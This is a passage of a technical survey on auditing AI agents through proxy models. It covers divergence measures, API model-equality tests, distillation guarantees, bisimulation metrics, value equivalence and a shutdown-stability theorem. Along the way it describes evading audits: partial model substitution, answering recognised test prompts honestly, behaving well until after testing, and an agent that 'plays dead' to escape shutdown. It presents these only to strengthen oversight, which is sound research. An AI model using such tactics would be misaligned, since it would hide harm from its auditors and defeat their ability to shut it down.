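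KL divergence doesn't distinguish the two proxies. It is infinite for both, in either direction, because each proxy sometimes takes an action that the agent never takes in that state, and the agent sometimes takes an action that the proxy never takes. KL is also the easiest measure to misjudge from data. In an episode without special requests, Proxy A and the agent give every action the same probability, so the logarithm of the ratio is zero. About 90% of samples of 100 episodes contain no special request, and an auditor with such a sample will estimate Proxy A's divergence as zero when it is infinite.

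Giving the proxy a little randomness makes the divergence finite but not very informative. If Proxy A paid 1% of special requests and escalated the rest, KL(*p* ‖ *q*) would be about 0.001 × log 100, or 0.0046. Pinsker's inequality would then show only that TV is at most 0.048, nearly fifty times its true value.

The distances based on harm rank the proxies correctly, but they cannot be estimated from data without special requests, and neither can the harm-based measure built on *Q*ₕ and *V*ₕ.

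### Testing whether an API serves the right model

Companies that offer a language model through an API sometimes change it to save money, for example by storing its parameters at lower precision (*quantization*). To detect such changes, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, sampled replies to the same prompts from the API and from a trusted copy of the model. They then estimated the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two distributions of replies, using a kernel that counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. If the estimate is larger than chance variation would explain, the test rejects the hypothesis that the distributions are equal.

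They first tried the test on changes they had made themselves, using five models and sets of 25 prompts from Wikipedia, with replies of up to 50 tokens. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a difference that exists) of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions. It was much weaker against the mildest quantization. The test also used replies to the Wikipedia prompts to detect further training on code, so a change made for one task can show up in another.

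In the summer of 2024, the test flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints that served four of Meta's Llama models. Each audit cost less than $1. One provider's version of a small Llama model was about as far from Meta's original as an entirely different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was.

MMD was only a moderate guide to how much a difference between endpoints mattered. On a set of programming problems, it explained about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between two endpoints. Some pairs had a high MMD simply because they got the problems wrong in different ways.

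*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) later applied the test to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, and found several that differed from the official versions. Cai, Shi and colleagues pointed out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that a dishonest provider could evade the test by sending only some requests to a cheaper model, or by recognising likely test prompts and answering those with the genuine one. Partial substitution is very effective against MMD. If a provider substitutes a fraction ρ of replies, the MMD is ρ times its value under full substitution, and the squared MMD, which Gao and colleagues estimate, is ρ² times as large. At 10% substitution, the squared MMD is only 1% of its full value. An agent that behaves differently from its proxy on a small share of requests is hard to detect for the same reason, whether or not anyone intended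 the difference.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) avoids recognisable test prompts by using prompts that look like ordinary traffic. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses the variation among honest providers, which choose their own sampling settings and default instructions. Versions of the MMD test and the rank-based test adapted to allow for this variation had no power to detect 10% substitution with 200 requests.

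API-TAIL counts individual replies that would be very surprising from the claimed model, after adjusting for shifts that affect the whole batch. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. It detected 10% substitution with a power of at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings, but it detected nothing in one setting where the substitute was the previous release of the same model. Counting unusual replies works better than averaging when only a few replies differ, but the sample still has to include some of them.

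Passing a test for differences does not show that a proxy matches the agent. Gao and colleagues' test did not flag 20 of the endpoints, but those endpoints may still have served the wrong model. In *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, Liu and Gandy (2026) explain that a test may fail to reject equality because it has too little data. They propose tests that start from the opposite hypothesis, that the distance between the two distributions is at least some margin θ, and declare the distributions equivalent only if the data reject that hypothesis. This limits the risk of wrongly declaring them close.

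Liu and Gandy found that versions of the test based on a normal approximation can make this error too often when the margin is small, and an auditor of rare harms would need a small margin. Their resampling versions control the error better but have less power. They also suggest a way to set the margin θ to the smallest difference the test can reliably detect. In an audit, the margin should instead depend on how much harm the auditor tolerates, even if the available sample is then too small for any proxy to pass.

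*Ventor-QTest* (2026) notes that a provider may switch hardware, number formats or routing over time, so even a sound comparison from one period may not hold in another.

### Telling a student from its teacher

The guessing game can also measure how well a small "student" model imitates a larger "teacher". Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, calls a student indistinguishable from its teacher on a given distribution of prompts if no judge of a given kind, with set limits on queries and computation, has an advantage above ε. The *advantage* is the judge's probability of being right minus ½, so for single replies it is at most half the total variation distance.

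Hasan wrote 5,000 prompts in ten categories, including coding, summarization and safety-sensitive questions. The student models trained on the teachers' replies to 4,000 of them, and the other 1,000 were kept for testing. For the Qwen models, the teacher had 3 billion parameters and the student 0.5 billion. Training raised the average similarity in meaning between the two models' replies from 0.788 to 0.862, out of a maximum of 1.

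A third model, from the Llama family, then acted as the judge. It saw the teacher's and the student's replies to the same prompt and had to identify the teacher's. Its advantage was 0.158 before training and 0.081 afterwards, so training roughly halved it. These figures cover only the prompts on which the judge gave the same verdict when the order of the two replies was swapped, which were 64% of all prompts before training and 53% after. If the inconsistent verdicts are counted as 50/50 guesses, the advantages over all prompts are about 0.10 and 0.04.

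A classifier trained to recognise the student's replies did better. Its advantage fell from 0.278 to 0.098, which implies total variation for a single reply was still about 0.2 or more after training. For a pair of Llama models, one trained classifier was right 49.9% of the time after distillation and another 54.5%. An auditor who had tried only the first would have concluded that there was no remaining difference between the models.

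The judges may also have detected differences that do not matter to an audit. The Llama judge's remaining advantage was largest on prompts about style and format, on noisy or reworded prompts, and on technical questions. Hasan therefore also proposes a game in which the judge sees only a label for each reply, such as whether it refuses the request. This removes differences in wording, and the auditor can choose labels that match the audit decision. When the number of training prompts increased from 500 to 4,000, the share of replies on which the Qwen student and teacher agreed about refusing rose only from 86.1% to 87.6%.

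These were small models, and Hasan generated the prompts from templates instead of taking them from real use. The numbers are weak evidence about current agents, but the method would work on those agents too.

### Guarantees from reverse-KL training

Developers often train a student by minimising the reverse divergence KL(*q* ‖ *p*), where *p* is the teacher's distribution and *q* the student's. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, studied how close the result is guaranteed to be. Their learner chooses from a finite set Π of candidate students, none of which has to match the teacher exactly. After *n* episodes, the guarantee for the chosen student *q̂* has the form

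KL(*q̂* ‖ *p*) ≤ *C*₁ · min KL(*q* ‖ *p*) + *C*₂ · log(|Π| / δ) / *n*

with probability at least 1 − δ. The first term depends on the best candidate in Π and does not shrink with more data. If every candidate is too simple to reproduce some behaviour of the agent, no amount of training will fix that. The second term is the cost of having limited data.

Liu and colleagues' method achieves this with *C*₁ and *C*₂ both proportional to a constant *B* when the teacher reveals its full action probabilities in each state. They prove that no method can improve on this *C*₂ in general, and that any method matching it needs a *C*₁ of the same order. *B* limits how far the divergence can be concentrated in a few runs. *B* can grow with episode length, so the guarantee may be weaker for long tasks even though length does not appear in the formula.

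Common training methods can do much worse. Liu and colleagues constructed a two-step task with two candidate students, one almost perfect and one bad. The bad student keeps visiting a state where the good one would perform terribly but would almost never go. A method that scores both students on the visited states can therefore keep choosing the bad one. Liu and colleagues' method avoids this by giving less weight to states that the student being scored would rarely reach.

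If the teacher's feedback reveals only the probability of the action that the student took, training on the student's runs can require far more episodes, because the student may never try the actions that the teacher prefers. Training on the teacher's runs avoids these extra episodes, under a stronger assumption about how much more probable a run can be under a student than under the teacher. Liu and colleagues obtained a guarantee of the same form for the Hellinger distance, with constants that do not depend on *B*.

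A proxy can have a small reverse divergence and still lack the behaviour an auditor is looking for. Suppose one request in a thousand is special, and the agent pays half of these and escalates the other half, while the proxy escalates all of them. KL(*p* ‖ *q*) would be infinite, but the reverse divergence would be about 0.001 × log 2, or 0.0007, because it averages over the proxy's runs, which never contain a harmful payment. This proxy would therefore be rated nearly perfect in training that minimises the reverse divergence.

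The small value still limits how often the agent can cause harm. If a proxy never makes a harmful payment, the probability that an episode of the agent contains one is at most 1 − exp(−KL(*q* ‖ *p*)). Here the limit is 0.0007 and the true probability is 0.0005. An auditor who tolerates one such episode in 1,000 could therefore allow the agent, but one who tolerates none could not, because the limit is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

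## Comparing what follows from each state (bisimulation metrics)

*Bisimulation metrics* give a distance for each pair of states, so an auditor can use them to find the situations in which two policies differ, which isn't possible with a single distance between whole trajectories. Two states are close if similar things happen in them and if they lead, with similar probabilities, to states that are themselves close. The auditor can compare the agent and the proxy in the same situation, and the distance includes both the immediate difference and its later consequences.

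### Equivalent states

The idea comes from the theory of concurrent programs, where Milner and Park studied around 1980 when two processes can match each other's every move. Later researchers extended it to processes that move at random, and then to MDPs. A *bisimulation* sorts the states of an MDP into classes so that any two states *s* and *s*′ in the same class meet two conditions for every action *a*:

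1. The immediate reward is the same. In an audit the reward is the harm function, so *h*(*s*, *a*) = *h*(*s*′, *a*).
2. The probability of moving into each class *C* is the same, so *P*(*C* | *s*, *a*) = *P*(*C* | *s*′, *a*).

The definition is circular, but this is harmless. Many sortings can satisfy it (putting every state in a class of its own always does), and two states are *bisimilar* if at least one of these sortings puts them together. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) also requires bisimilar states to have the same *labels*, which are yes-or-no facts such as "unsafe" or "goal reached". If only the labels or only the rewards matter, one can drop the other.

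One algorithm for finding the bisimilar states starts with all states in one class. It splits any class whose members differ in reward or in their probabilities of moving to the current classes, and repeats this until no class splits. Its running time grows with the number of actions times the cube of the number of states.

Exact equivalence is too strict for most purposes, as Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004) argue in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*. Suppose one state leads to a harmful payment with probability 10% and another with probability 11%. They are not bisimilar, so by this definition they are no more alike than a safe state and a disastrous one. The probabilities in a model are also usually estimates, and two estimates are almost never exactly equal.

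### From equivalence to distance

Ferns and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no relation with a distance that satisfies

*d*(*s*, *s*′) = maxₐ { |*h*(*s*, *a*) − *h*(*s*′, *a*)| + γ · W_d(*P*(· | *s*, *a*), *P*(· | *s*′, *a*)) }

The first term is the difference in immediate reward. The second is the discounted difference in what follows. W_d is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, with *d* measuring the distance between next states. Two states are at distance 0 exactly when they are bisimilar. In the example above, if nothing else happens after the payment, the states are about 0.01 apart. Papers often multiply the first term by 1 − γ, which keeps the distance between 0 and 1 when rewards are in that range. With γ = 0.99, this divides every distance by 100.

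Since *d* appears on both sides, the equation might have no solution or more than one. Let *F* be the operation that takes a candidate distance and returns the right-hand side. If two candidates differ by at most δ for every pair of states, then the average distance over which any given plan moves probability also differs by at most δ between them, and so does the smallest average distance over all plans. The harm terms are the same for both candidates, so the results of applying *F* differ by at most γδ.

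*F* multiplies the gap between any two candidates by at most γ. There cannot be two solutions, because *F* would have to leave both unchanged while also bringing them closer together. Applying *F* repeatedly, starting from *d* = 0, leads to the only solution, the *fixed point*. After *n* rounds, the result accounts for differences over *n* steps. Ferns and colleagues showed that the remaining error is at most γⁿ on the scale from 0 to 1, so at γ = 0.99, 688 rounds are enough to bring the error below 0.001.

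To compare two separate systems, one treats them as a single system with no moves between the halves and measures the distance between their starting states. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) uses this definition. The two systems can have different numbers of states, which helps when the proxy is much smaller than the agent. For example, *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently* (Calo, Jonsson and colleagues, 2024) compared random movement on a nine-cell grid with random movement through four connected rooms, each a rotated copy of the grid. The distances followed the symmetries of the larger layout.

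### Comparing policies instead of environments

Because this version of the metric takes the maximum over actions, it compares environments. An agent and its proxy share an environment, so each state is at distance 0 from itself whatever the two policies would do there, and any proxy would get a perfect score.

The *on-policy* version fixes the two policies first. Let *h*_π(*s*) be the average harm of the agent's action in state *s*, and *P*_π(· | *s*) the distribution of its next state, with *h*_π̂ and *P*_π̂ the same for the proxy. Then

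*d*(*s*, *s*′) = |*h*_π(*s*) − *h*_π̂(*s*′)| + γ · W_d(*P*_π(· | *s*), *P*_π̂(· | *s*′))

Here *s* is a state of the agent's Markov chain and *s*′ is a state of the proxy's. Actions that neither policy takes no longer count. The averages can hide some randomness, since harm of 1 half the time has the same one-step average as harm of 0.5 every time. An auditor who cares about this difference can include the chosen action in the state.

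The version over all actions is still useful when nobody knows which policy will run, because its guarantees hold for families of policies.

In the payments example, suppose the requests continue forever with γ = 0.99. The steps then have a total weight of 100, the same as in an episode of 100 equally weighted requests. If harm is the only reward and there are no labels, requests fall into two classes under the agent: special requests, which lead to harm, and all others. Proxy B produces the same two classes with the same probabilities, so it is bisimilar to the agent. Under Proxy A, no request leads to harm, so there is only one class.

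Let *u* be the average distance between the agent and Proxy A over all requests. One request in 100,000 produces an immediate difference of 1, which contributes 0.00001 to the average. The distance at the next request also averages *u* and is weighted by 0.99, so *u* = 0.00001 + 0.99*u*, which gives *u* = 0.001. The distance is therefore 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099 starting from an ordinary request and 1.00099 starting from a special one.

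The last two columns of the table show what happens if the request and the action also count as labels, and two steps have a difference of 1 whenever anything about them differs.

| Starting request | A, harm only | B, harm only | A, all labels | B, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special | 1.00099 | 0 | 1.00099 | 4.95 |
| Ordinary, where B acts differently | 0.00099 | 0 | 0.00099 | 5.95 |
| Any other ordinary request | 0.00099 | 0 | 0.00099 | 4.95 |
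| Average | 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 | 5 |

Nothing in this example carries over from one request to the next, so the averages equal the Wasserstein distances over whole episodes, and only the rows add new information. An auditor who requires a small distance on average would accept Proxy A, while one who requires a small distance in every state would reject it because of the special requests. But an auditor can fill in the row for special requests only after finding one.

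### What a small distance guarantees

The distance limits how much the total discounted harm can differ. If *V*_π(*s*) is the harm to expect from the agent starting in state *s*, and *V*_π̂(*s*′) the harm to expect from the proxy starting in *s*′, then

|*V*_π(*s*) − *V*_π̂(*s*′)| ≤ *d*(*s*, *s*′)

The proof is by induction on the rounds of *F*. The totals differ by at most the difference in harm now plus γ times the difference in expected later harm. If the bound already holds for later harm, the Wasserstein term bounds that second difference. For Proxy A, the bound equals the actual difference from an ordinary request, where the agent does 0.00099 more discounted harm than the proxy.

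A large distance does not imply a large difference in total harm. Suppose the agent's next step does harm of 1 with probability 1% and otherwise none, the proxy's next step always does harm of 0.01, and neither does any harm afterwards. Their expected harm is the same, but they are about 0.02 apart because the metric compares how the harm is distributed. (Value equivalence, the subject of the next section, requires only that chosen expected values match.)

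Discounting weakens the guarantee for harm that comes late. Suppose an agent behaves exactly like a safe proxy for 1,000 steps and then does harm of 1 at every step forever. At γ = 0.99, the distance between the two at the start is only about 0.004. Raising γ makes the metric more sensitive to such an agent but also harder to compute, and it loosens most of the bounds auditors could use to estimate it.

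### Strictness and the choice of labels

Ferns and colleagues' metric avoids the problem they raised with exact equivalence, because a small change in a probability produces only a small distance. The metric can still be too strict for an audit. With requests and actions as labels, Proxy B is 5,000 times as far from the agent as Proxy A, although only Proxy B is useful for finding harmful payments.

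Choosing fewer labels fixes that, but the metric does not measure anything without a label or a reward. If the harm function does not count leaks of customer data, a proxy that never leaks data can be at distance 0 from an agent that leaks it every day.

In the metric's defence, the auditor can fit the distance to the audit decision by choosing the labels. Total variation can't be fitted this way because it counts every difference. A few labels can also cover many properties. Delgrange and colleagues explain that the distance is the largest difference in the value of any property that a certain logic can express with the labels and rewards. One such property is that the agent reaches its goal without first entering an unsafe state. An auditor who has labelled the goal and the unsafe states gets a bound for all these properties without having to list them.

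This is a good reply for harms the auditor has thought of, but it doesn't help with others. Using a label as broad as "anything differs" brings back the strictness the auditor was trying to avoid.

### The cost of computing the metric

Each round of computing the metric requires a Wasserstein distance for every pair of states and, in the original version, for every action. Ferns and colleagues estimated that a round takes about |*A*| · |*S*|⁴ · log|*S*| operations, where |*A*| and |*S*| are the numbers of actions and states. They also tried a metric based on total variation, which ran 100 to 10,000 times faster on a grid of 25 cells. At high discount factors, it was a poor guide to which states to merge, because loosening the tolerance abruptly changed the result from merging no states to merging all of them.

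Merging nearby states can produce a small proxy, but guaranteeing a small error in its values requires a very small tolerance. If every state is within ε of the centre of its cluster, on the scale from 0 to 1, the best achievable value from a state differs from that of its cluster by at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99, this bound is 20,000ε and total rewards can range from 0 to 100, so guaranteeing an error of at most 1 requires ε to be at most 0.00005.

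An earlier polynomial-time algorithm for Markov chains covers the on-policy version. For the version over all actions, Pérez showed that computing the metric is a special case of solving a *robust MDP*, in which an adversary chooses the transition probabilities from an allowed set. The adversary's choice corresponds to the pairing of next states that minimizes the distance. This gives a polynomial-time algorithm for any fixed discount factor. Researchers don't yet know how hard robust MDPs are to solve when the discount factor is part of the input.

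In tests on Frozen Lake, a game about crossing an icy grid with holes, the new algorithm cut the time for 25 cells from 333 seconds to 12, and for 100 cells from 88 minutes to about 5. With 400 cells there are 160,000 pairs of states, and no method finished, because the old one hit the two-hour limit and the new one ran out of memory. The tests used a discount factor of only 0.9.

Calo and colleagues proposed a faster approximate method for Markov chains. It converged quickly in their experiments, but their guarantee requires a number of rounds proportional to 1/(1 − γ)⁵, which is ten billion at γ = 0.99.

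None of these methods can handle a language-model agent directly, because it has far too many possible histories.

### Distilling an agent into a finite model

Instead of computing the metric exactly, an auditor can train a small finite model and use data to bound its distance from reality. Delgrange and colleagues' *Wasserstein auto-encoded MDP* (WAE-MDP) does this in five steps:

1. An encoder φ turns each real state into a short string of bits, called a *latent state*. Some bits are reserved for the labels, so the encoding never loses a label such as "unsafe".
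2. A second network learns how latent states follow one another and what reward each gives. Together with the latent states, this makes a finite MDP.
3. A *distilled policy* learns to choose actions from the latent state alone. Training reduces the Wasserstein distance between the long-run behaviour of the original policy, as the encoder represents it, and that of the distilled policy in the finite model.
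4. The distilled policy runs in the real environment, where samples give upper limits, with high confidence, on how wrong the finite model is.
5. A model checker analyses the distilled policy in the finite model, for example to find the probability of failure.

Step 4 measures two errors, averaged over the states *s* and actions *a* that occur when the distilled policy runs. The *reward loss* is the average gap between the real reward *r* and the model's reward *r̄*. The *transition loss* is the average Wasserstein distance between the next latent state in reality and the one the model predicts:

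*L*_R = E |*r*(*s*, *a*) − *r̄*(φ(*s*), *a*)|

*L*_P = E W(φ*P*(· | *s*, *a*), *P̄*(· | φ(*s*), *a*))

Here φ*P* is the distribution of the real next state after encoding, and *P̄* is the model's prediction. The losses bound the average distance between a real state and its latent version:

E *d*(*s*, φ(*s*)) ≤ (*L*_R + γ*L*_P) / (1 − γ)

Let *B* stand for the right-hand side, and let ξ(*s*) be the share of steps that the distilled policy spends in state *s* in the long run. For two real states *s*₁ and *s*₂ that the encoder maps to the same latent state, Delgrange and colleagues also give the bound

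*d*(*s*₁, *s*₂) ≤ *B* · (1/ξ(*s*₁) + 1/ξ(*s*₂))

The inverse probabilities arise because a small average distance still allows a large distance in a rare state. In the average, the distance for a state with share ξ(*s*) is multiplied by ξ(*s*), so if the average is at most *B*, that distance can be as large as *B*/ξ(*s*). The distance between *s*₁ and *s*₂ is at most the sum of two such terms, one for each state's distance to the shared latent state.

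The experiments used five standard control problems, including balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. The finite models had between 512 and 16,384 states. Training was up to ten times faster than with the researchers' earlier method, and the distilled policies performed as well as the originals. In the finite models, the discounted probability of failure ranged from 0 for driving a car up a hill to 0.07 for landing the spacecraft.

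The guarantees behind those probabilities were too loose to use. At γ = 0.99, the reported losses give a *B* of about 15 for the lander and 68 for Acrobot, a two-link pendulum and the worst case, even though two probabilities of failure can never differ by more than 1. The models were much more accurate than these bounds suggest. The total discounted reward from the starting state differed between the model and reality by 0.04 to 4.3. This is encouraging for these tasks, but it was measured from one starting state and is not a guarantee.

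Even a tight bound would cover only the distilled policy running in the real environment, as Delgrange and colleagues say explicitly. The original policy needs the full real state to choose an action, so it cannot run inside the finite model, where a model checker could analyse it. Training makes the two policies more similar, but neither bound includes the difference that remains. If the distilled policy for the payments agent were Proxy A, both losses could be zero and a proof that Proxy A never makes a harmful payment could be correct, even though the agent makes such a payment once in every 100,000 requests.

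The method is therefore a good way to replace an agent when the distilled policy performs as well as the original. Delgrange and colleagues found that distillation sometimes improved on the original by removing some of its fragility. As Bewley argued, such an improvement counts against a proxy when the original agent stays in use.

The state-by-state bound is weak for rare states, even for an operator who does replace the agent. For a state visited once in 100,000 steps, the bound is 100,000 times *B*. At γ = 0.99, it is below 1 only if *L*_R + γ*L*_P is below 0.0000001. The lowest value in the experiments was 0.15, more than a million times that threshold.

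### Language-model agents

Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) adapted the metric to language-model agents in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*. They wanted to know how consistently an agent acts when it runs twice from the same history. Such agents rarely have a reward at each step, so another language model, GPT-4.1, compares the two runs' actions. It scores a pair 0 if each action implies the other, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 otherwise. *Recursive Semantic Divergence* (RSD) is the expected discounted sum of these scores:

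*U*(*s*, *s*) = E Σₜ γ^*t* · score(*a*ₜ, *a*′ₜ)

Here *a*ₜ and *a*′ₜ are the actions at step *t* of two independent runs from *s*. RSD pairs the futures at random, whereas a bisimulation metric uses the pairing that minimizes the distance between them. Under RSD, a state can therefore have a positive distance from itself, which measures how unpredictable the agent is. A small neural network learns to estimate this distance from the history, so new runs aren't needed at every step.

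The score *U* is an upper bound on the probability that two runs contradict each other at the first step. If *U* is below ¼, the agent chooses from one group of equivalent actions with probability at least 1 − 2*U*. With *U* = 0.1, for instance, that probability is at least 80%.

Abichandani and colleagues fine-tuned small Qwen models with a reward for low RSD. The variation in progress between runs fell in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 50.5%. In the eighth it rose by 14%, partly because the model failed more often on one task. Fine-tuning lowered the RSD of a 7-billion-parameter model from 0.672 to 0.317 on general tool-use tasks, but barely changed it on airline customer-service tasks (0.873 to 0.875). A low RSD also doesn't show that an agent is safe, since an agent that makes the same harmful payment every time has an RSD of 0.

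An auditor could compare an agent with a proxy by taking one run from each. A perfect copy of an unpredictable agent would then get a positive score, so the auditor would have to subtract the average of the two models' own RSDs, much as the maximum mean discrepancy does. Pairing the runs step by step also creates false differences. If one run books a hotel and then a flight, and the other books the flight first, GPT-4.1 counts two contradictions even though both runs end with the same trip.

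The judge's accuracy matters more when harms are rare. GPT-4.1 labeled 2.3% of pairs of identical tool calls contradictory. At that error rate and γ = 0.99, a perfect copy of the payments agent would appear to be at a distance of 2.3 from it, over 2,000 times the true distance of Proxy A. The judge also labeled 6.1% of pairs of calls to the same tool with different arguments equivalent. Some of these pairs may have been equivalent, but a harmful payment can differ from a harmless one only in an argument.

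*What Can a Leaderboard Certify?* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses ideas from bisimulation to decide, before anyone looks at the scores, whether a comparison between two agents is fair. In its example, one writing module is better than another on the same evidence but gets a lower score because its own search stage found fewer papers. The paper bounds how much of a score gap could come from such differences in input. This bound ruled out 11 of 21 pairwise comparisons among seven published systems for writing literature reviews. An auditor comparing an agent with a proxy has the same reason to start both from the same state.

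### Carrying over a verdict about shutdown

A bound on expected harm doesn't always preserve a yes-or-no verdict. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) studied one such verdict in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*: whether an agent that lets itself be shut down in one environment will also do so in a similar one. They chose shutdown because a power-seeking agent, under almost any definition, would try to avoid it.

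In their model, some states are *safe states*, such as having shut down, which the agent cannot leave. An environment is (*N*, ε)-safe if every policy within ε of the best achievable reward reaches a safe state in at most *N* steps on average, from any starting state. To measure how far apart two environments are, they match each state in either environment with the closest state in the other, using the metric over all actions, and take the largest of these distances.

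They proved that for every (*N*, ε)-safe environment there is some δ > 0 such that any environment less than δ away from it is (*N* + 1, ε/2)-safe, provided that every state in the new environment that is not safe is more than √δ away from every safe state.

The theorem fails without that condition, because an agent could "play dead". Suppose a safe environment is changed so that every path to shutdown leads instead to a new state that looks almost the same as shutdown. In that state, the agent can choose an action that earns a tiny reward and has a tiny probability of letting it escape at each step. If that probability is 0.001, the agent stays there for 1,000 steps on average and then resumes its activity. The reward and the chance of escape barely affect the metric, but all nearly optimal policies in the new environment avoid shutdown forever.

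This is a rare proof of premise 3 of a proxy audit, that a safety property carries over whenever a criterion holds. The criterion must include the separation of safe states, because closeness in the metric is not enough. However, the theorem compares two environments, not an agent and its imitator. It could help an auditor who tests an agent in a simplified copy of its real environment. The agent would have to be nearly optimal in both environments for a reward that the auditor knows, and few current agents meet that condition.

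Gunter and colleagues also note that the δ in the theorem may be extremely small, and that an agent can resist shutdown for a while, or do harm, before it stops. They add that any environment becomes "safe" by their definition if every step has a 1-in-*N* chance of shutting the agent down, which is only a small change when *N* is large.

For language models they use a different approach, because a model that gives every output some probability can never be certain to shut down. They measure safety as the probability of reaching a safe state, and closeness as the distance between *embeddings*, the lists of numbers the model uses to represent its inputs. They then bound how quickly that probability can fall as the inputs change. This avoids computing a bisimulation metric and applies to one fixed policy, which is what an auditor has. However, they warn that the changes it permits may again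 be too small to matter in practice.

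## Matching only the quantities the auditor cares about (value equivalence)

A bisimulation metric can assign a large distance to two policies even when their expected harm is the same. If an audit decision depends only on expected harm, a proxy that matches the agent's expected harm is good enough, however differently it behaves. *Value equivalence* is a criterion that requires a match only on the quantities that matter for the decision. It comes from model-based reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a model of its environment and plans with it. Such a model can't be right about everything, and value equivalence defines which of its errors are harmless.

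### The Bellman operator

Take a policy π and any function *v* that assigns a number to each state. The *Bellman operator* 𝒯_π turns *v* into a new function:

𝒯_π*v*(*s*) = E[*h*(*s*, *a*) + γ*v*(*s*′)]

The policy chooses *a* in state *s*, and *s*′ is the next state. If *v* is a guess at the total discounted harm still to come, 𝒯_π*v* is usually a better guess, because it calculates the first step and guesses only the rest. Applying 𝒯_π repeatedly converges from any first guess to the *value function* *V*_π, the expected discounted harm from each state.

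For the payments agent, suppose again that requests continue forever and γ = 0.99, and start by guessing 0 everywhere. The first application gives 1 for a special request and 0 for an ordinary one. The second gives 1.0000099 and 0.0000099, since the next request might be special. With further applications, the values converge to 1.00099 and 0.00099.

### Which models count as equivalent

In this theory a model consists of a reward function and a transition rule, which gives the probabilities of the next state. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call two models value equivalent for a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱 if

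𝒯_π*v* = 𝒯̃_π*v* for every π in Π and every *v* in 𝒱

Here 𝒯 is the operator under one model and 𝒯̃ is the operator under the other. If every function in 𝒱 has the same value in two states, a model can predict one in place of the other and still pass. Adding a function to 𝒱 that has different values in the two states exposes the error.

Each added policy or function is another requirement for a model to meet, so the set of equivalent models can only shrink or stay the same. If all policies and all functions are included, only a perfect model is left. But adding a function that is a weighted sum of functions already in 𝒱 doesn't shrink the set, because its expected value is the same weighted sum of their expected values.

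Grimm and colleagues also worked out how fast the set of equivalent models shrinks. With 10 states and 3 actions, a transition rule has 270 free numbers. If the reward function is known and three suitable policies are used, an equivalent model can vary in at most 150 dimensions with five independent functions and in none with ten.

This matters most when the model is too small to get everything right. The same paper proves that fitting such a model to observed transitions by maximum likelihood, the standard method, can miss a value-equivalent model even when one is available.

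### Proper value equivalence

A year later, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, removed the need to choose functions. They apply the operator *k* times instead of once and let *k* grow without limit. The starting function then stops mattering, and the requirement becomes

*Ṽ*_π(*s*) = *V*_π(*s*) for every policy π in Π and every state *s*

Many imperfect models can meet this requirement even when Π contains all policies. For example, if the background of a video game never affects the score, a model can predict the background wrongly and still meet it.

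Models that are equivalent in this sense for all policies are sufficient for optimal planning. Each policy has the same values in the model as in the real environment, so a policy with the highest value from every state in the model is also optimal in the environment. Matching all the deterministic policies is enough, but omitting even one of them can break this guarantee. If the omitted policy is the only optimal one and the model ranks it below another, the planner will choose a worse policy.

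### From environments to agents

These theorems compare two models of an environment under the same policies. An auditor instead compares the policies of an agent and its proxy in a single environment, so applying the theorems to a proxy is an inference that goes beyond what Grimm and colleagues proved.

One way to carry the idea over is to treat the agent and its environment as a single process, and the proxy and the environment as another. The auditor's list of harm functions replaces the reward. A list of operating conditions replaces the set of policies. It contains the environment as it stands and each restriction the auditor might impose, such as a spending cap. The proxy is then value equivalent to the agent if

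*V*_π(*s*; *h*, *c*) = *V*_π̂(*s*; *h*, *c*)

for every harm function *h* and condition *c* on the lists and every state *s*. Requiring equality only on average over starting states would be weaker. A proxy that paid a different, equally rare type of request would pass.

The planning argument still works. A restriction that minimises the proxy's expected harm also minimises the agent's, because the two expected harms are equal. Ranking the restrictions correctly would be enough for this, but equality also means that the agent's expected harm is within a limit exactly when the proxy's is. Premise 3 of a proxy audit therefore holds for any safety property that depends only on these expected harms.

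*Minimal Mental Models* (Pynadath and Marsella, 2007) had already compared models of other agents by their consequences. In its example, a simulated school bully must predict how a teacher will punish him. Two models of the teacher are equivalent if the bully loses no expected utility by acting on the wrong one. Of 66 candidate models, each type of bully needed 4 or 5 to tell apart everything the teacher might do, but only 2 to 4 to avoid losing utility. Which models a bully could merge depended on what he wanted, just as a proxy that suits one auditor can mislead another.

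*A Value Equivalence Approach for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (Conroy, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) uses the name "value equivalence" for a similar idea. Its method merges two models of an opponent if both give the player the same expected value. But two opponents can be equally dangerous and still call for different responses, which this test misses. Pynadath and Marsella's test avoids this problem by calculating how much worse the player does by responding to the wrong model.

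The auditor doesn't have to fix the harm function exactly. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe each state by *k* features, such as whether a car has just collided or is in the middle lane. Let μ(π) be the list of expected discounted totals of these features under policy π. If harm is a weighted sum of the features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1, then

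|agent's expected harm − proxy's expected harm| ≤ ‖μ(π) − μ(π̂)‖

where the right-hand side is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two lists. An auditor who matches the totals can therefore leave the relative weights of the harms to somebody else.

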